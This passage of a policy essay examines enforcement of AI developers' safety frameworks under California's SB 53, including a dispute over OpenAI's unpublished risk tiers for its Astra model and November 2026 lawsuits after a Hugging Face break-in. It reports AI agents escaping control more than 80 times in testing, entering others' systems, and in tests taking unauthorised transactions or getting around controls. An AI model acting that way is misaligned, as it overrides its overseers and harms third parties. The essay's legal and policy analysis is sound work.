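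OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and the newer document as an explanation of how its practices fit the regulations.

OpenAI's promises were less definite than the accusation suggests. It wrote that it uses tiers "where appropriate and practicable". It called its approach to manipulation exploratory, along with most of its tiers for loss of control. It said it would publish "details of these assessments" when a model launched, but did not explicitly promise to publish a tier.

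The omission also matters more for some risks than for others. OpenAI rated Astra's hacking ability as Critical under the Preparedness Framework. That framework's definition of Critical closely resembles the top hacking tier in the newer document, so a reader could work out the missing tier fairly easily. The manipulation risk category comes from the European code and is not among the catastrophic risks SB 53 defines.

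The serious gap concerns loss of control. OpenAI wrote that it reviews the tiers for each category before deciding whether to accept a risk. If OpenAI did this review for Astra, SB 53 required it to publish a summary of the assessment; if not, OpenAI needs to explain how it followed its own framework.

OpenAI's best answer is probably that it published the relevant evidence, even though it didn't name a tier. In its safety overview for Astra, OpenAI reported that the model was much less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take destructive actions in realistic tests, such as making unauthorised transactions or getting around controls. That is evidence about loss of control, but it shows only that Astra behaved better than an older model, not which tier it belonged in.

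No court has considered the allegation, and as of early December 2026 California had not announced a penalty for it under SB 53. The maximum penalty would be $3 million if a court counted each release as one violation, or $12 million if it counted every missing category separately. A ruling might matter more than the penalty, since it would settle how far a company can use phrases like "where appropriate" to avoid complying with a framework that the law requires it to follow.

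### The lawsuits of November 2026

California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face break-in. The caption of the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, but not SB 53. Four days earlier, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits had sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division under the Unfair Competition Law.

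The two cases combine several claims, and only one of them depends much on what a company had said:

| Claim | What it rests on | What the plaintiff must show |
|---|---|---|
| California: misleading statements | OpenAI's assurances | The assurances were likely to mislead the public |
| California: unauthorised access | OpenAI's conduct | Its business practices let agents enter other people's systems unlawfully |
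| California: public nuisance | Harm and danger | Unsafe testing threatens a considerable number of people, and the danger outweighs the social value |
| Nonprofits: unfair practices | Harm and danger | Developing the models is unlawful or unfair, and the plaintiffs have lost money or property because of it |

For the first claim, California says OpenAI repeatedly assured people that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments. The state alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, missed signs that its agents had been escaping for weeks, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. OpenAI's assurances were mostly claims about its current practice, so California does not have to prove that the company secretly intended to break a promise.

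The nuisance claim does not depend on OpenAI's pledges, because the break-in happened and California can argue that the testing was dangerous. Pledges may still be useful as evidence, because a company that has published a policy on secure testing can hardly claim that nobody could have foreseen the danger.

California is asking the court to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). At that rate, 400 violations would match SB 53's $1 million penalty, and California courts can count each misleading communication as a violation. In 2022 an appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of medical implants, at $1,250 for each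 violation.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab had identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since the break-in, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has yet ruled on any of the claims.

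The investigation behind the suit has already improved detection somewhat. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced it in September and served a subpoena around the start of October. The California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) says his department was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance. OpenAI then told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. But a company with good lawyers can delay providing information, even when a subpoena gives investigators a right to it. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that, according to the state's complaint, OpenAI had not answered the state's detailed questions, and much of what it handed over was blog posts and redacted messages.

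The nonprofits ask for much more: an order to stop the five companies from developing or deploying new models. Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* reports that they accuse the companies of endangering public health and interfering with other people's computer systems. To show their own loss, the nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat. California's Supreme Court accepted that kind of loss in a 2023 case, so this part of the argument should be far easier to win than persuading a judge to halt much of an industry.

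Much of the nonprofits' evidence is what the companies have said about the dangers. They quote Altman's remark in 2015 that AI would probably "lead to the end of the world" and Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". The nonprofits argue that these warnings were right. If this argument succeeds, company lawyers will probably advise executives to stop making such statements, which would leave the public less well informed.

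### Whether enforcement teaches companies to promise less

The same objection applies to pledges. If a company is penalized for breaking its own rules while a rival with no rules faces no penalty, the company has a reason to write weaker rules.

In the worked example, this could keep a careful firm from making a pledge. Suppose the firm expects to lose 6 by keeping its pledge but sees a 20% chance that competition will raise that loss to 30. As before, it gains 10 from being believed and expects to lose 20 by breaking the pledge. A new law then adds a fine of 20 for a detected breach, which raises the expected loss from breaking the pledge to 30.

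| Rules | Careful firm's expected cost | Does it pledge? |
|---|---|---|
| No fine | 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 20 = 8.8 | Yes |
| Fine, and no way to withdraw | 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 30 = 10.8 | No |
| Fine, but it can withdraw openly at a cost of 25 | 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 25 = 9.8 | Yes |

The careless firm always loses 30 by keeping the pledge, so it stays silent under all three sets of rules. In the second row, the law therefore deters only the other firm, whose pledge gave outsiders accurate information. That firm pledges again if it can withdraw later, which SB 53 allows as long as the company publishes the change and its reasons.

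Anthropic's behaviour fits the objection fairly well. It endorsed SB 53, but published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law shortly before it took effect. Gallagher describes this document as much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards for them. Anthropic's detailed commitments therefore stayed in the Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company had not offered for legal enforcement. OpenAI made a similar division in May, writing that its Preparedness Framework would cover practices that "go beyond current legal requirements".

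A company might reasonably want a separate document that follows the laws' own definitions and computing thresholds, and OpenAI gave roughly this reason. But this doesn't explain why Anthropic's legal text needed to be so much weaker.

SB 53 also doesn't seem to be the reason Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Staff were discussing that change in January 2025, eight months before Newsom signed the law, and they cited competitors and security requirements they couldn't meet. The evidence suggests that legal enforcement made Anthropic careful about which promises it put in the binding document, but it doesn't show that Anthropic would otherwise have kept the stronger ones.

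The division gives a company only limited protection, because the laws on misleading statements cover both documents. If Anthropic said it was following its voluntary policy when it was not, California could still act. But the company avoids liability for simply failing to do what the voluntary policy describes. Its employees also lose some protection, because breaking a voluntary rule is not in itself a violation that SB 53 protects them for reporting.

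### Setting a minimum

Legislators can answer the objection by deciding some of the content themselves. A company cannot promise less than the law requires, and it need not worry that a less careful rival will gain an advantage by promising nothing. A minimum that covered every developer would also remove much of Anthropic's reason for making its promises depend on what other developers do.

Gallagher argues that outside audits would not be enough without such a minimum. An auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed its compliance framework, because the company designed it to be easy to pass. Her model is American financial reporting, where an expert nonprofit body writes the accounting rules under the supervision of the SEC. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed a similar system for AI in which the government would set the results it wanted and licensed private bodies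 would compete to develop ways of achieving them.

Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, thinks SB 53's lack of detailed rules may instead be a strength, because the technology changes too quickly for policymakers to define the best standards. Karnofsky's account of Anthropic's early rules gives this view some support, since even the company's experts struggled to predict which safeguards would make sense two years later.

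OpenAI has asked for more legislation, at least in public. In August 2026 it urged California to add rules to SB 53, saying they would help "raise the safety and security bar across the industry" (Fortune, 2026). In June it had proposed a federal law built on SB 53, the RAISE Act and a bill in Illinois. The Institute for Security and Technology warned in an analysis that the federal proposal's main requirements depended on things that do not exist yet, including accepted methods for measuring loss of control and a supply of certified assessors.

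Legislatures could set some minimum rules before those methods are ready. They could require every developer to publish a rating for each risk it has named, which would have settled most of the dispute over Astra. They could also forbid developers to weaken their frameworks in the weeks before releasing a model, or require them to show their test logs to an outside auditor. A rule that set the level of danger at which development must stop would be much harder to write well.

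States may not be able to add such rules. Gallagher reports that in March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws, but did not propose any federal requirement for safety frameworks or independent checks. If Congress followed this recommendation, American companies could lose their legal duty to follow their own frameworks at home but still have one in Europe.
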